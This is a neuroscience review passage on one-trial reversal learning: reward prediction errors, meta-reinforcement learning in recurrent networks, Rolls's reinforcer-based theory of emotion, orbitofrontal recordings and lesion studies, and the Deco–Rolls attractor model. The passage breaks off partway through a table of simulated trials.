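# Meta-reinforcement learning in recurrent networks as a model of fast prefrontal reversal, and its bearing on Rolls's theory of emotion

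## Reversal learning, reinforcement learning and Rolls's definition of emotion

Reversal learning is the ability to switch choices when the rewarded and unrewarded options are swapped. Experimenters use it to measure how flexibly animals, people and artificial learners adapt to change. With enough practice, monkeys and people can switch after a single unrewarded choice. The standard models of learning from reward switch much more slowly because they adjust their estimates a little at a time.

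Meta-reinforcement learning is one explanation for the difference. A slow training procedure adjusts the connections of an artificial neural network over many related tasks. The trained network can then adapt quickly to a new task through its activity, while its connections stay fixed. One proposal in neuroscience is that the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead, gets its speed in a similar way. This proposal also bears on the theory of emotion, because Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist at the Oxford Centre for Computational Neuroscience, defines emotions in terms of rewards and punishers and considers fast reversal a characteristic of the emotional system in primates.

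### The reversal task

In the simplest version of reversal learning, a subject chooses repeatedly between two options, one that always brings a reward and one that never does. The experimenter then swaps them without warning. Because the good option never fails while it is good, the first missing reward proves that the swap has happened. The best policy is therefore to stay with an option after a win and leave it after a loss, which misses exactly one reward per reversal. Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a task of this kind to people and macaques in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*.

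Many experiments make the rewards uncertain. Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, analysed recordings from two monkeys on such a task. On each trial the monkey held its gaze on a dot for 400 to 800 milliseconds, then two pictures appeared, one on each side, and the monkey chose one by looking at it. The better picture was rewarded 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. A block lasted 80 trials, and the two probabilities swapped once, somewhere in the middle 20. A missing reward could therefore be due to bad luck or a reversal. Because even the better picture went unrewarded 30% of the time, a monkey that switched after every missing reward would keep abandoning the right choice.

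Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, call these two sources of doubt expected and unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is doubt about which option is correct on a given trial, and unexpected uncertainty is doubt about when the options will reverse. They varied expected uncertainty by using schedules of 80/20, 70/30 and 60/40, and their monkeys found the better option more often when the two probabilities were further apart.

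Sang and colleagues compared policies that switch after a fixed number of consecutive failures, on a 75/25 schedule. Switching after two failures did best, with a reward on about 63% of trials. The best number of failures to wait for depends on the schedule and on how often reversals occur (see the calculation below).

### Value, prediction error and dopamine

The value of an option is the reward that a learner can expect from it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) defines value more generally as the sum of all the rewards expected to follow from a state under the learner's present way of choosing, with later rewards counting for less. Model-free learning estimates values, or preferences among actions, from rewards alone, without any representation of how the task works. Choosing then takes little computation, since the learner only has to look up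 stored numbers. But Jensen points out that such methods need a lot of experience and adapt badly when the environment changes. A model-based learner keeps a description of the task and uses it when choosing to work out what each action would lead to.

What drives model-free learning is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. For a learner that moves from state s to state s′ and collects a reward r on the way, the full expression is

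δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is value and γ is a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. The term γV(s′) is there because a situation can be good on account of what comes after it. In a two-option reversal task each trial ends with its outcome, and one choice does not alter what is on offer next. That term therefore drops out, which leaves r − V. The learner then moves its estimate a fraction a of the way towards what it actually got:

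V = V + a(r − V)

The fraction a is the learning rate.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace this rule to Leon Kamin's experiments on blocking in rats. Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a new cue together with the old one. The rats did not learn about the new cue, although the outcome followed it just as reliably. Evidently, an animal learns from an outcome only if it is surprising, even when the cue and outcome occur close together in time. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 expressed this idea as a formula, and the update above is its simplest case. Computer scientists later extended the model to events that unfold in time.

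In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that dopamine neurons in the midbrain of macaques behaved very much like the error term. Between 55 and 80% of the neurons in those experiments fired more when a reward, or a cue that predicted one, came unexpectedly. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and their firing did not change when a fully expected reward came. These findings led to the theory that dopamine carries the prediction error to other parts of the brain, where it changes the strength of connections between neurons. Steinberg and colleagues later found causal evidence. When they stimulated dopamine neurons in rats with light, the rats learned about a cue that they would otherwise have ignored because of blocking.

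The account is now in some doubt. Dudhabhate and Costa consider the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but also list dopamine neurons whose firing looks nothing like a reward prediction error, and experiments in which dopamine supports learning without any reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in rats and found that it also followed errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animal. Dopamine may well carry a broader kind of error than the formula describes. Reversal poses a separate problem for the formula, which would remain even if dopamine matched r − V perfectly.

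### Gradual updating compared with inference

Suppose a learner has a learning rate of 0.1. The old option has always given a reward of 1, so its value is 1, and the other option's value is 0. The rewards then swap. Each failure multiplies the old option's value by 0.9, so after seven failures in a row it is still 0.48. The untried option's value is still 0, because the rule only updates the option that the learner chose. The old option would therefore have the higher value even after seventy failures.

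Such a learner eventually finds the reward because its choices are partly random. Modellers usually assume that the probability of picking the untried option is 1/(1 + exp(β(V_old − V_untried))), where β sets how strictly choice follows value. With β = 3, this learner tries the other option on about 5% of trials before the reversal and on about 19% after seven failures.

A higher learning rate does not solve the problem. Even at a = 1, where one failure erases everything the learner knew about the old option, that option's value only falls to 0, the same as the other's, so the learner chooses between them at random. One-trial reversal requires a definite switch on the next trial, even to an option that the subject has not yet seen rewarded.

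Rolls, Vatansever and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Rule-Based Reward Reversal and the Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex*, used a task that makes this demand clear. Each trial shows only one of two shapes. Pressing a button for the good shape wins 25 points, and pressing for the bad one loses 25. After an unexpected loss on the good shape, the participant should press for the other shape the next time it appears, even though all their experience with that shape so far favours not pressing.

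A learner that knows that options reverse can do this. It treats which option currently pays as a latent state, a fact about the task that it must infer rather than observe. When rewards are deterministic, the inference is trivial, because a failure happens only if the options have swapped. One failure therefore raises the probability of a reversal to 1, which lowers the expected value of the old option and raises that of the untried one.

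With a 70/30 schedule the learner has to weigh evidence. The old option fails with probability 0.3 if no reversal has happened and 0.7 if one has, so by Bayes's rule each failure multiplies the odds of a reversal by 7/3. If the learner starts with a 5% probability of a reversal, the odds are 1 to 19, and four failures in a row raise them to (7/3)⁴ ÷ 19, which is about 1.56 to 1, or 61%. The fourth failure is the first to bring the probability above one half, which makes the other option more likely to be rewarded.

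| Failures in a row | Gradual updating: value of old option | Gradual updating: value of untried option | Inference, certain rewards: probability of a reversal | Inference, 70/30 rewards: probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 100% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0 | 100% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0 | 100% | 78% |
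| 6 | 0.53 | 0 | 100% | 89% |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0 | 100% | 95% |

A reward multiplies the odds of a reversal by 3/7, so it cancels one failure. The 70/30 column also leaves out the chance that a reversal happens during the run of failures. If that chance is 5% on every trial, the third failure already makes a reversal slightly more likely than not (51%).

The gradual learner also does badly on the 70/30 schedule. Suppose it has sampled both options and holds accurate values of 0.7 and 0.3. After the reversal, it takes nine failures in a row to bring the old option's value below the other's. Such a run is rare, because the old option still yields a reward 30% of the time. On average, the old option's value falls towards 0.3 but stays a little above the outdated estimate for the alternative, so here too the learner depends on luck or random exploration to switch.

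Some learners fall between gradual learning and inference. *Anodal tDCS over the medial prefrontal cortex enhances behavioral adaptation after punishments* reports that people can also take account of what the option they did not choose would have brought. Suppose the gradual learner does this by treating each failure of one option as a success of the other. With starting values of 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, it comes to prefer the untried option at the seventh failure. The plain rule never produces this preference, but the switch is still six trials too late. *Older adults fail to form stable task representations during model-based reversal inference* compared several such learning rules with Bayesian inference and found that inference better explained people's choices in a probabilistic task.

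The comparison is not quite fair, because the inferring learner was given the structure of the task, while animals have to learn it. *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* describes an experiment in which macaques chose between pairs drawn from five pictures worth one to five drops of juice, and the order of the values reversed midway through a session. With a new set of pictures in every session, two monkeys needed 30 to 50 trials to adapt to the reversal, even after months of training. An inferring learner would need hardly any. In the model of inference from the preprint of the same work, picture i is worth either i or 6 − i drops, so a single surprising result from any picture except the middle one settles the values of all five.

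Fast reversal therefore depends on knowledge that the learner must have acquired earlier. When a subject acquires it through many reversals, psychologists call it a reversal learning set.

### Weights and activity

A biological or artificial neural network can store what it has learned in its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units, or in its activity, which is the pattern of firing at a given moment. The dopamine account is about weights, which usually change slowly. Activity can change completely in a fraction of a second, but in a network where signals only travel forwards, it disappears as soon as the input does.

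A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, and so carries information from one step to the next. In its basic form,

h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t))

where h(t) is the activity at step t, x(t) is the input, W and U are the weights, and f is a fixed function that keeps the activity within bounds. In a reversal task the input might consist of the pictures on the screen, the last choice and whether that choice paid. Suppose that training has left the network with one stable pattern of activity for "the left picture pays" and another for "the right picture pays". A missing reward enters through x and can push the activity from one pattern to the other before the next choice, and no weight has to change. In such a network the weights hold the knowledge that options reverse, while the activity holds the current guess about which of them is paying.

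In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to get such a network without designing it by hand. They trained the weights of a recurrent network with an ordinary, slow reinforcement learning algorithm, and fed the network its own actions and rewards along with its observations. The trained weights encode a fast learning algorithm, and the network's activity holds that algorithm's state during the present task. The outer loop is the slow change of weights across many tasks, and the inner loop is the fast change of activity within one.

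Rolls and colleagues argue that model-free reinforcement learning cannot account for one-trial reversal, because it is slow and has no mechanism for switching the rule about which stimulus is currently rewarded. This is true of the update V = V + a(r − V), but not necessarily of a recurrent network whose weights come from model-free training, since the inner loop may work quite differently from the outer loop that produced it. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

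### Rolls's definition of emotion

Rolls (1990), in *A Theory of Emotion*, defined emotions as states produced by instrumental reinforcers. Such a reinforcer is an event that, when it depends on an action, changes how likely that action is to recur. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines emotions as "states elicited by the presentation, termination, or omission of rewards and punishers", provided that these states have particular functions. A reward is something an animal will work for, and a punisher is something it will escape or avoid.

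Rolls's examples differ in whether a reinforcer is delivered, omitted or stopped. A pleasant touch or praise produces happiness, and the sound of a fast-approaching bus produces fear. Missing an expected reward produces frustration or anger if the individual can do something about it, and sadness if not. A punisher that stops or does not come produces relief. Each reinforcer has its own version of these states, so missing out on ice cream feels different from missing out on a caress. Rolls thinks there may be around a hundred unlearned reinforcers, and with the many learned ones and differences in intensity, the scheme covers a very wide range of emotions.

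Rolls separates emotion from motivation by timing. Motivation is an animal's state while it anticipates a reward and works for it, and emotion is its state after the reward arrives or fails to arrive. A learned signal also counts as a reward, so the sight of food alone can please the animal.

The definition needs the condition about functions because, without it, any internal change caused by a missing reward would count as frustration, even in a very simple machine. In 1990 Rolls listed several functions, including communication, social bonding and preparing the body for action. By 2025 he put first the role of emotion in learning goal-directed actions, a kind of learning that has two stages.

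Rolls describes two stages of learning. In one, an animal learns what a stimulus is worth. After it sees a fruit and finds that it tastes sweet, the sight of the fruit produces an emotional state. Rolls assigns this learning to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. The learning can take a single trial, and in primates it can reverse just as quickly. In the other stage, the animal learns which action obtains the reward, such as climbing the tree or, for a person, paying in a shop. Rolls places this mainly in the anterior cingulate cortex, further back on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. It may be slower because the animal has to try different actions.

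An emotional state between the stimulus and the action serves to make behavior flexible. The 1990 paper illustrates this with an animal that has learned to escape a shock when a tone sounds. If it has learned only to jump left at the tone, then when a barrier blocks the left it must take more shocks until it hits on another response. If the tone makes it afraid, the fear remains when the left is blocked, and the animal can look for any other way out. Well-worn habits lack this intermediate state, so Rolls excludes them from his definition of emotion. He treats conscious feeling as part of a larger problem, and thinks goal-directed action could occur without the reasoning system that he links to consciousness.

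In Rolls's theory, reversal learning matters because it changes the reward value of a stimulus. When the previously rewarded option first fails, an expected reward is omitted, a situation Rolls connects with frustration. Some neurons in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex respond when this happens. Because behaviour can reverse as soon as the reward fails, Rolls argues that the emotional system of primates uses a model of the task. He assigns the dopamine error signal a different role, in the slow formation of habits in the striatum.

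Meta-reinforcement learning challenges that division. If a slow, model-free error signal can train a recurrent network to reverse its choice after one failure, then the kind of learning that Rolls connects with habit could have produced the ability he connects with emotion. Would such a network have only fast reversal, or also the other features Rolls associates with emotion?

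## One-trial reversal in monkeys and people

Rolls's view that primates reverse by using a model of the task grew out of recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Thorpe, Rolls and Maddison (*The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, 1983) recorded from 494 orbitofrontal neurons in three rhesus macaques during a go/no-go task. On each trial, a shutter opened for 1.5 seconds to reveal one of two stimuli, such as a red or a green plaque, and the monkey either licked a tube or held back. Licking at one stimulus delivered about 0.2 ml of fruit juice, and licking at the other delivered the same amount of unpleasantly salty water. The experimenters often swapped which stimulus gave juice during a session. All three monkeys learned to adjust quickly, licking only at the other stimulus after the good one had unexpectedly given them salty water.

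### Neurons that follow the reward

In this task, 8.6% of the neurons responded differently to the two stimuli. Some kept responding to the same stimulus after a reversal, so they evidently followed its appearance. Others switched to the other stimulus when it took on the first one's meaning. Still others responded to one particular stimulus only while it was rewarded.

The change could take only one trial. One neuron responded to the sight of a syringe from which the monkey had drunk saline, but did not respond to the syringe while it held glucose. On the fifth trial the experimenters switched from glucose to saline, and on the sixth the neuron responded, although the syringe looked the same. When they switched back to glucose, the response faded more gradually.

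This is learning in one trial, but not one-trial reversal, because the monkey had tasted saline from that syringe. The harder test is whether the monkey changes its response to the other stimulus, which it has not tried since the swap. Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, a review with the same title as the 1983 paper, holds that macaques pass this test. After the monkey is punished for choosing the previously rewarded stimulus, the neurons respond to the other one as rewarding the next time it appears, and the monkey chooses it.

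The second study Rolls cites for this supports it less well. Rolls, Critchley and colleagues (1996), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Neurons*, trained three macaques to lick for a sweet solution and to avoid saline. The stimuli were a triangle and a square in one version of the task and two odours in the other.

| After a reversal | Shapes (17 neurons) | Odours (28 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron switched to the other stimulus | 12 | 7 |
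| Neuron stopped distinguishing the two | 4 | 12 |
| Neuron did not change | 1 | 9 |
| Average number of trials for the monkey to reverse | 14 | 75 |

Fourteen trials is fast, but it is slower than one-trial reversal. That count runs until the monkey was 85% correct, so the first signs of switching may have come earlier. But in the one case that the paper follows trial by trial, the monkey wrongly licked at the formerly good square three times and passed up the newly good triangle three times before it first licked at the triangle. The neuron changed sooner, and its response to the square dropped after the first mistake. In 23 of 30 comparisons with shapes, the neuron changed before the behaviour did or at the same time.

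In 1996, Rolls and colleagues explained all this as very fast associative learning. They proposed that connections from neurons that respond to sights or smells to neurons that respond to taste strengthen or weaken as the pairings change. Rolls now thinks this explanation fails for shapes, because an association between the triangle and its taste cannot change before the monkey has licked at the triangle again. Alternatively, the brain may hold a rule about which stimulus is currently rewarded, and Rolls and Gustavo Deco have built a circuit model that works this way.

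### Neurons that respond to a missing reward

A rule of this kind needs a signal to switch it. Thorpe and colleagues found neurons that responded when the monkey made an error and needed to reverse. One was silent on most trials, whether the monkey got juice or saline, but fired when the monkey licked expecting juice and tasted saline because the stimuli had just swapped roles. The published trace covers two reversals and three such errors, so the monkey apparently needed two errors to switch after one of the reversals.

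Rolls calls these cells negative reward prediction error neurons because they fire more when the outcome is worse than expected, whereas dopamine neurons fire less. Their firing also lasts much longer than the outcome. The neuron in the trace fired for many seconds and was sometimes still active when the next trial began. Activity that lasts into the next trial could allow a failure to influence the next choice without any change in the connections between neurons.

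Such neurons are uncommon. Rosenkilde and colleagues, using different tasks, found 10 among 140 orbitofrontal neurons in 1981. They are also specialised, with some responding when juice stops coming, some when saline replaces it, and others when the experimenter withdraws food that was approaching the monkey's mouth. Rolls suggests that this variety could let an animal reverse in one task or context without disturbing what it knows about others. Rolls and Deco (2016), in *Non reward neural mechanisms in the orbitofrontal cortex*, link an over-reactive system of this kind to depression and an under-reactive one to impulsive behaviour.

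### The human experiment

The 2020 button-pressing task described earlier was a human version of the monkey task. Rolls and colleagues scanned the brains of 21 graduate students at Fudan University in Shanghai while they did it. The two shapes were a triangle and an inverted triangle, and participants had two seconds to press the button or hold back.

| | Press | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Shape that currently pays | +25 points | −25 points |
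| Shape that currently does not pay | −25 points | −5 points |

Each participant did 100 trials, with a reversal every 8 to 12 trials. The task also included control trials, in which participants were supposed to press for a circle but not for a square. Neither shape affected the score.

The researchers counted a reversal as perfect only if the participant pressed for the formerly bad shape and held back from the formerly good one the next time each appeared. Of 189 reversals, 181 (96%) met this standard, and the other eight took two trials.

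Both halves of the standard are needed. If p is the probability that a shape is currently rewarded, pressing is worth 25p − 25(1 − p) points on average and holding back is worth −25p − 5(1 − p), so pressing is better whenever p is above 2/7, or about 29%. A participant who lost track after the surprise and gave each shape an even chance should therefore press for both. Participants who held back from the formerly good shape showed that they were not just confused.

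The formerly bad shape's own reward history cannot explain why participants pressed for it. Nothing had happened to that shape since they last correctly left it alone, so a learner that keeps a separate record for each shape should hold back as before. Yet participants almost always pressed on the first trial after a reversal. If they had relied on each shape's own history, they should have pressed only about 4% of the time, the rate at which they pressed by mistake on ordinary trials with the bad shape.

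A simple rule of repeating an action that wins and changing one that loses would not help either. A participant following it would hold back on the trial after a losing press, which is right if the same shape appears again and wrong if the other one does. The participant must connect the loss with the shape and infer that pressing for the other shape will now win.

Rolls and colleagues accept that a reinforcement learning algorithm could do the task if someone gave it a model of how reversals work, but the explanation would then lie in the model rather than the algorithm. This leaves open where the model comes from. Participants in this experiment did not start with one. The researchers never told them the rules, and they learned the task in practice trials before the scan, acquiring what Rolls and colleagues call a reversal learning set.

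The published analysis starts after that learning had finished. Rolls and colleagues give this as a reason for not fitting reinforcement learning models to the data, since participants made almost no errors and had little left to learn. They also excluded three people who did not reverse reliably in one trial or did not win more than 200 points. The 96% therefore comes from people who had already mastered the skill. We cannot tell from it whether they acquired the skill gradually, through something like the slow outer loop of meta-reinforcement learning, or guessed after one or two swaps that the shapes trade places. Guessing seems quite likely for graduate students. Monkeys cannot be told the rules either, but they have far more practice, so they may have acquired the skill differently.

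### Activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex

The main comparison in the scans was between reversal trials and ordinary trials with the good shape. Participants pressed the button in both, but lost 25 points on reversal trials and won 25 on ordinary ones. Reversal trials produced more activity in the right lateral (outer) orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring inferior frontal gyrus. The effect was much weaker on the left. Activity also rose in the anterior cingulate cortex, the anterior insula and the inferior parietal cortex. Winning points activated a part of the orbitofrontal cortex nearer the midline.

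Rolls and colleagues checked whether the large difference in points could explain the result. The lateral region was also more active on reversal trials than on control trials worth no points. An ordinary loss of 5 points activated it only weakly, and this effect was not significant after correction for the number of brain locations tested.

These checks do not fully isolate reversal. Participants lost five times as many points on a reversal trial as on a correct response to the bad shape. The reversal trial was also rare and surprising, and it signalled that the participant should change the rule. These features always occur together in a task where rewards are certain. An experiment could separate them only by including some surprising losses that require no change in behaviour. The scans fit well with the macaque neurons that respond to a missing reward, but they do not show that this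 region switches the rule.

### Lesions that impair reversal and lesions that spare it

For decades, studies of brain damage seemed to show clearly that the orbitofrontal cortex is necessary for reversal. In 1970 Iversen and Mishkin found that monkeys with damage at the outer edge of the region kept choosing an object after it no longer earned a reward. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and Outcome Expectancies* (2011), a review chapter, lists fifteen studies that found similar deficits in rodents, monkeys and people, and calls this one of the more reliable links between a brain area and behaviour. In the chapter's example, rats with orbitofrontal damage learned which of two odours predicted sugar as quickly as healthy rats did, but needed about twice as many trials to relearn the odours after they were swapped.

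Human patients are especially important to Rolls because they connect reversal with emotion. In 1994 Rolls, Hornak and colleagues gave patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes a task almost identical to the one in the 2020 scans, and the patients kept responding after the reward had stopped. In later work by Hornak and colleagues, patients whose surgery had damaged the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides were poor at reversal. They also reported changes in how they felt sadness, anger, fear and happiness, and people who rated their behaviour described them as less sensitive to others' moods.

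Two groups later made more selective lesions in macaques. In the older experiments, surgeons usually removed tissue by suction, which can also cut nerve fibres connecting other areas. In 2013 Rudebeck and colleagues instead injected a toxin that kills neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex but leaves passing fibres intact. Their monkeys reversed normally. The monkeys had trouble adjusting their choices when a food lost its value because they had just eaten a lot of it, so the lesions did have an effect. Rudebeck and colleagues concluded that the older reversal deficits came from cut fibres.

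Four years earlier, Kazama and Bachevalier had also found normal reversal after damaging only areas 11 and 13, towards the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex, with either a toxin or suction. Cut fibres therefore cannot fully explain why some lesions impair reversal, and the location of the damage must also matter.

Rolls's 2025 review does not cite Kazama and Bachevalier, but it comes closest to a reply by distinguishing two parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. The medial part, which includes areas 11 and 13, represents rewards. The lateral part, in area 12, responds when an expected reward does not arrive, and the human scans showed reversal activity there. Rolls also cites a 2017 experiment by Rudebeck and colleagues, in which damage to this lateral area made monkeys worse at updating their choices when the probability of getting food changed. Rudebeck and colleagues call the area ventrolateral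 prefrontal cortex, while Rolls calls it lateral orbitofrontal cortex, so part of the disagreement is about names.

If Rolls is right about area 12, the selective lesions missed the critical area. But in the older recordings, Rolls and colleagues found their neurons in both medial and lateral parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, and those that reversed were not clustered in one part. If monkeys can reverse without the medial areas, the reversing neurons there may reflect a switch that other neurons cause.

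The selective-lesion experiments may not have measured one-trial reversal, a possibility Rolls's review does not raise. Experiments on object reversal usually count how many errors an animal makes before it reaches a set level of accuracy. A monkey that takes many trials to get there could be relearning the value of each object separately. A lesion might leave this slow relearning intact and still abolish the ability to switch after one failure, which such a monkey had never shown.

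The objection also applies to most of the older monkey experiments, which used tasks of the same general type. If normal performance on these tasks is weak evidence about one-trial reversal, so is poor performance. The patients were given a task suited to one-trial reversal, but their injuries and surgery cut passing fibres as well as destroying neurons. A decisive experiment would destroy only the neurons in area 12, in monkeys that already switch after a single failure.

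### How many neurons should reverse

*Orbitofrontal Cortex and Outcome Expectancies* accepts that the orbitofrontal cortex is needed for reversal but rejects the idea that it learns unusually fast. In rats, only about a quarter of the orbitofrontal neurons that distinguished two odours switched when the odours swapped, and the neurons as a group did not switch. Rats reversed more slowly when the researchers found switching neurons. In the basolateral amygdala, 55 to 60% of such neurons switched, and they did so sooner. The chapter proposes that the orbitofrontal cortex instead signals which outcome to expect, and that other areas, which do the relearning, need this signal to detect errors.

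The rats were smelling odours, and their result matches the macaque result for odours, where 7 of 28 neurons, also a quarter, reversed. The higher macaque figure, 71% reversing completely, was for neurons that distinguished shapes. The two sides may have been describing a difference between smell and vision more than one between species or theories. Rolls and colleagues suggest that links between smell and taste change slowly because an animal needs flavours to stay stable, while the sight of an object is only a provisional guide to its value. The comparison does not answer the chapter's point about the amygdala. Rolls and colleagues report that amygdala neurons in monkeys rarely reverse, but the chapter cites a monkey study that found the opposite.

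### Rodents, macaques and people

Rolls and colleagues describe one-trial reversal as a primate specialisation that rodents cannot perform. They think it evolved partly for social life, where a slight frown can be enough reason to change the subject. Elsewhere in the same paper, they make the weaker claim that rodents are "not known to be able to perform" this kind of reversal.

The weaker version is closer to the evidence. One of the studies they cite, by Boulougouris, Dalley and Robbins in 2007, tested how damage to different parts of the frontal cortex affects rats' ability to reverse between two locations, not how fast a well-trained rat can become. In 1996 Rolls and colleagues relied on a review by Reid and Morris, which concluded that rats do not seem to acquire a reversal learning set for odours. But the macaques in the 1996 experiment, despite long experience, needed 75 trials on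 average to reverse odours, so slow odour reversal does not distinguish rats from monkeys.

Rolls also argues from anatomy. Rodents have only the part of the orbitofrontal cortex that corresponds to a small region at the back of the primate orbitofrontal cortex. Primates also have a highly developed visual area that recognises objects from any angle and sends this information to the orbitofrontal cortex. These differences could well make visual reversal easier for a monkey than for a rat, but they do not show that a rat could never learn to switch after one failure. Experiments in which mice quickly infer changed values, covered in a later section, are evidence against a strict divide between rodents and primates.

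Primates also differ from one another. Sang and colleagues compared 32 people with three macaques (207 sessions) on the task described earlier, in which a single missing reward signals a reversal.

| | People | Macaques |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals that followed the best policy | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Switches after an unrewarded choice | 96.2% | 70.7% |
| Rate of further errors after the first missing reward | 1.7% | 10.5% |

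Macaques can evidently switch after one failure, but less reliably than people. A fixed rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss best described people's choices, while an incremental learning model best described those of macaques, even though gradual learning had no advantage in this task. Good scores on reversal trials are therefore weak evidence that an animal infers which option is rewarded, since a fast enough incremental learner can score almost as well.

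Brain scans from the same study complicate the focus on the orbitofrontal cortex. Reward prediction errors appeared in much the same regions in both species, and orbitofrontal activity was about equally useful in each for predicting whether the subject would stay or switch. The large differences were in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. The dorsolateral region contributed about seven times as much to the predictions in people as in macaques. Sang and colleagues could also work out the best next choice from activity in the macaque brain, often when the monkey chose badly. They infer that macaques register the error but use it less effectively than people do.

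Training could explain part of the gap between the species. Sang and colleagues compared people with one another on a single task to try to rule out training as the reason for the link between brain activity and performance. People who stayed closer to the best policy had prefrontal activity that better predicted that policy's choices. This supports a role for the prefrontal cortex in using errors well, but it does not show how macaques would perform with the same experience of reversals as people. Such experience clearly matters. The macaques described earlier that saw new pictures in every session remained slow to reverse, while those of Thorpe and colleagues switched repeatedly between the same few stimuli.

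## A hand-built network that reverses by switching a rule

If monkeys and people reverse by holding a rule about which stimulus is currently rewarded, some neurons must keep that rule active from one trial to the next, and a missing reward must be able to switch it to another rule. In *Synaptic and spiking dynamics underlying reward reversal in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Deco and Rolls (2005) simulated a circuit that does both, and in the same year they made it part of a wider theory of the prefrontal cortex in *Attention, short-term memory, and action selection* (2005). They set the circuit's connections by hand, so it shows how a network can reverse in one trial if it already has the right structure.

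### Rules as self-sustaining activity

An attractor is a pattern of activity that sustains itself. If the neurons in a group excite one another strongly, then once enough of them are firing, each gets enough input from the others to keep firing after the original stimulus has gone. Suppose two such groups excite a shared set of inhibitory neurons, which suppress both groups in return. The more active group then silences the other. The network has two stable states and stays in one until something disturbs it, so it can serve as a short-term memory.

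Deco and Rolls used integrate-and-fire neurons, a standard simplification that describes each neuron by a single voltage V:

C dV/dt = −g(V − V_L) − I

Here C is the neuron's capacity to store charge, g is how easily charge leaks out, V_L is the resting voltage, and I is the current that arrives through synapses, the connections from other neurons. By convention, excitatory current is negative, so it raises V. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V drops back. Simulating individual spikes lets researchers compare the model with recordings from single neurons. It also gives the network some randomness, which matters for the switch.

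An earlier model by Deco and Rolls, from 2003, also used a rule to control behaviour. They based it on an experiment by Asaad and colleagues, in which monkeys saw an object and, after a delay, moved their eyes left or right. In one task the correct direction depended on which object had appeared, and in the other it depended on where the object had appeared. The model handled both tasks because an outside input favoured the neurons for one mapping or the other, but the modellers set that input. In the reversal model, a separate attractor network holds the rule, and a missing reward can change that rule.

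### From the rule to the response

The rule network contains two competing populations of neurons. One is active when the triangle brings juice and the square brings salty water, and the other is active when these outcomes are swapped.

A second network turns the sight of a shape into a response. At its first level, one population responds to the triangle and another to the square. At its last level, a reward population makes the model lick and a punishment population makes it hold back. Four populations lie between these levels, one for each pairing of a shape with reward or punishment.

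A triangle excites both of its middle populations, which then compete. The active rule sends extra excitation to one of them, which wins. If the rule is "triangle is rewarded", the triangle-with-reward population becomes active and excites the reward population, so the model licks. Under the opposite rule, the model does not lick when it sees the triangle.

The middle level gives a purpose to some puzzling neurons recorded in macaques. Rolls (2011), in *Chemosensory Learning in the Cortex*, describes neurons that respond to a green stimulus when green means juice but not to a blue one when blue means juice. Such a neuron is a poor guide to value because it misses half of the rewarded stimuli. In the model, this selectivity is useful because a rule can switch the neuron on or off without affecting the neurons for other combinations.

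Rolls and Grabenhorst (2008) also match other recorded cells to the model. Neurons that respond to whichever stimulus is currently rewarded correspond to its last level, and error neurons that respond to a missing reward provide the signal to switch. They also say that the model predicts further types of neuron in the orbitofrontal cortex. Rule neurons would be the most informative to find. They should fire throughout a run of trials, whichever shape is on the screen, and stop when the rewarded shape changes. Wallis and colleagues (2001) had already reported neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that encode abstract rules.

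Rolls and Grabenhorst think the orbitofrontal cortex suits this mechanism better than the amygdala because its excitatory neurons have many connections with one another. But they also describe such connections as typical of the whole cerebral cortex, so their argument gives no reason to place the rule in the orbitofrontal cortex rather than, say, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where Sang and colleagues found a large difference between people and macaques.

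### How a missing reward changes the rule

When the model licks and gets saline instead of juice, an error signal excites the inhibitory neurons in the rule network for 50 milliseconds. Deco and Rolls give two figures for the signal's strength, 500 and 900 extra spikes per second. The larger is a little over a third of the 2,400 spikes per second that each neuron normally receives from outside the network. The inhibition silences both rule populations and carries no information about which rule should come next.

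That information comes from synaptic depression, a temporary weakening of recently used synapses. Each spike multiplies the probability that a synapse will release its chemical transmitter by 0.994, and between spikes the probability drifts back towards 1. Without recovery, a hundred spikes would lower it to about 55%. The neurons for the current rule have been firing for several trials, so they now excite one another less effectively than the neurons for the other rule would.

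After the inhibition ends, a steady input to both populations starts them firing again, irregularly at first. The population with the fresher synapses normally wins, and the new rule's activity then sustains itself, as the old rule's did.

Deco and Rolls illustrate this with a run of six trials that contains two reversals.

| Trial | Shape | Rule at the start | Middle population that wins | Response | Result |
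|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triangle | Triangle pays | Triangle with reward | Lick | Juice |
| 2 | Square | Triangle pays | Square with punishment | Hold back | Nothing |
| 3 (reversal) | Triangle | Triangle pays | Triangle with reward | Lick | Saline, and the rule switches |
| 4 | Square | Square pays | Square with reward | Lick | Juice |
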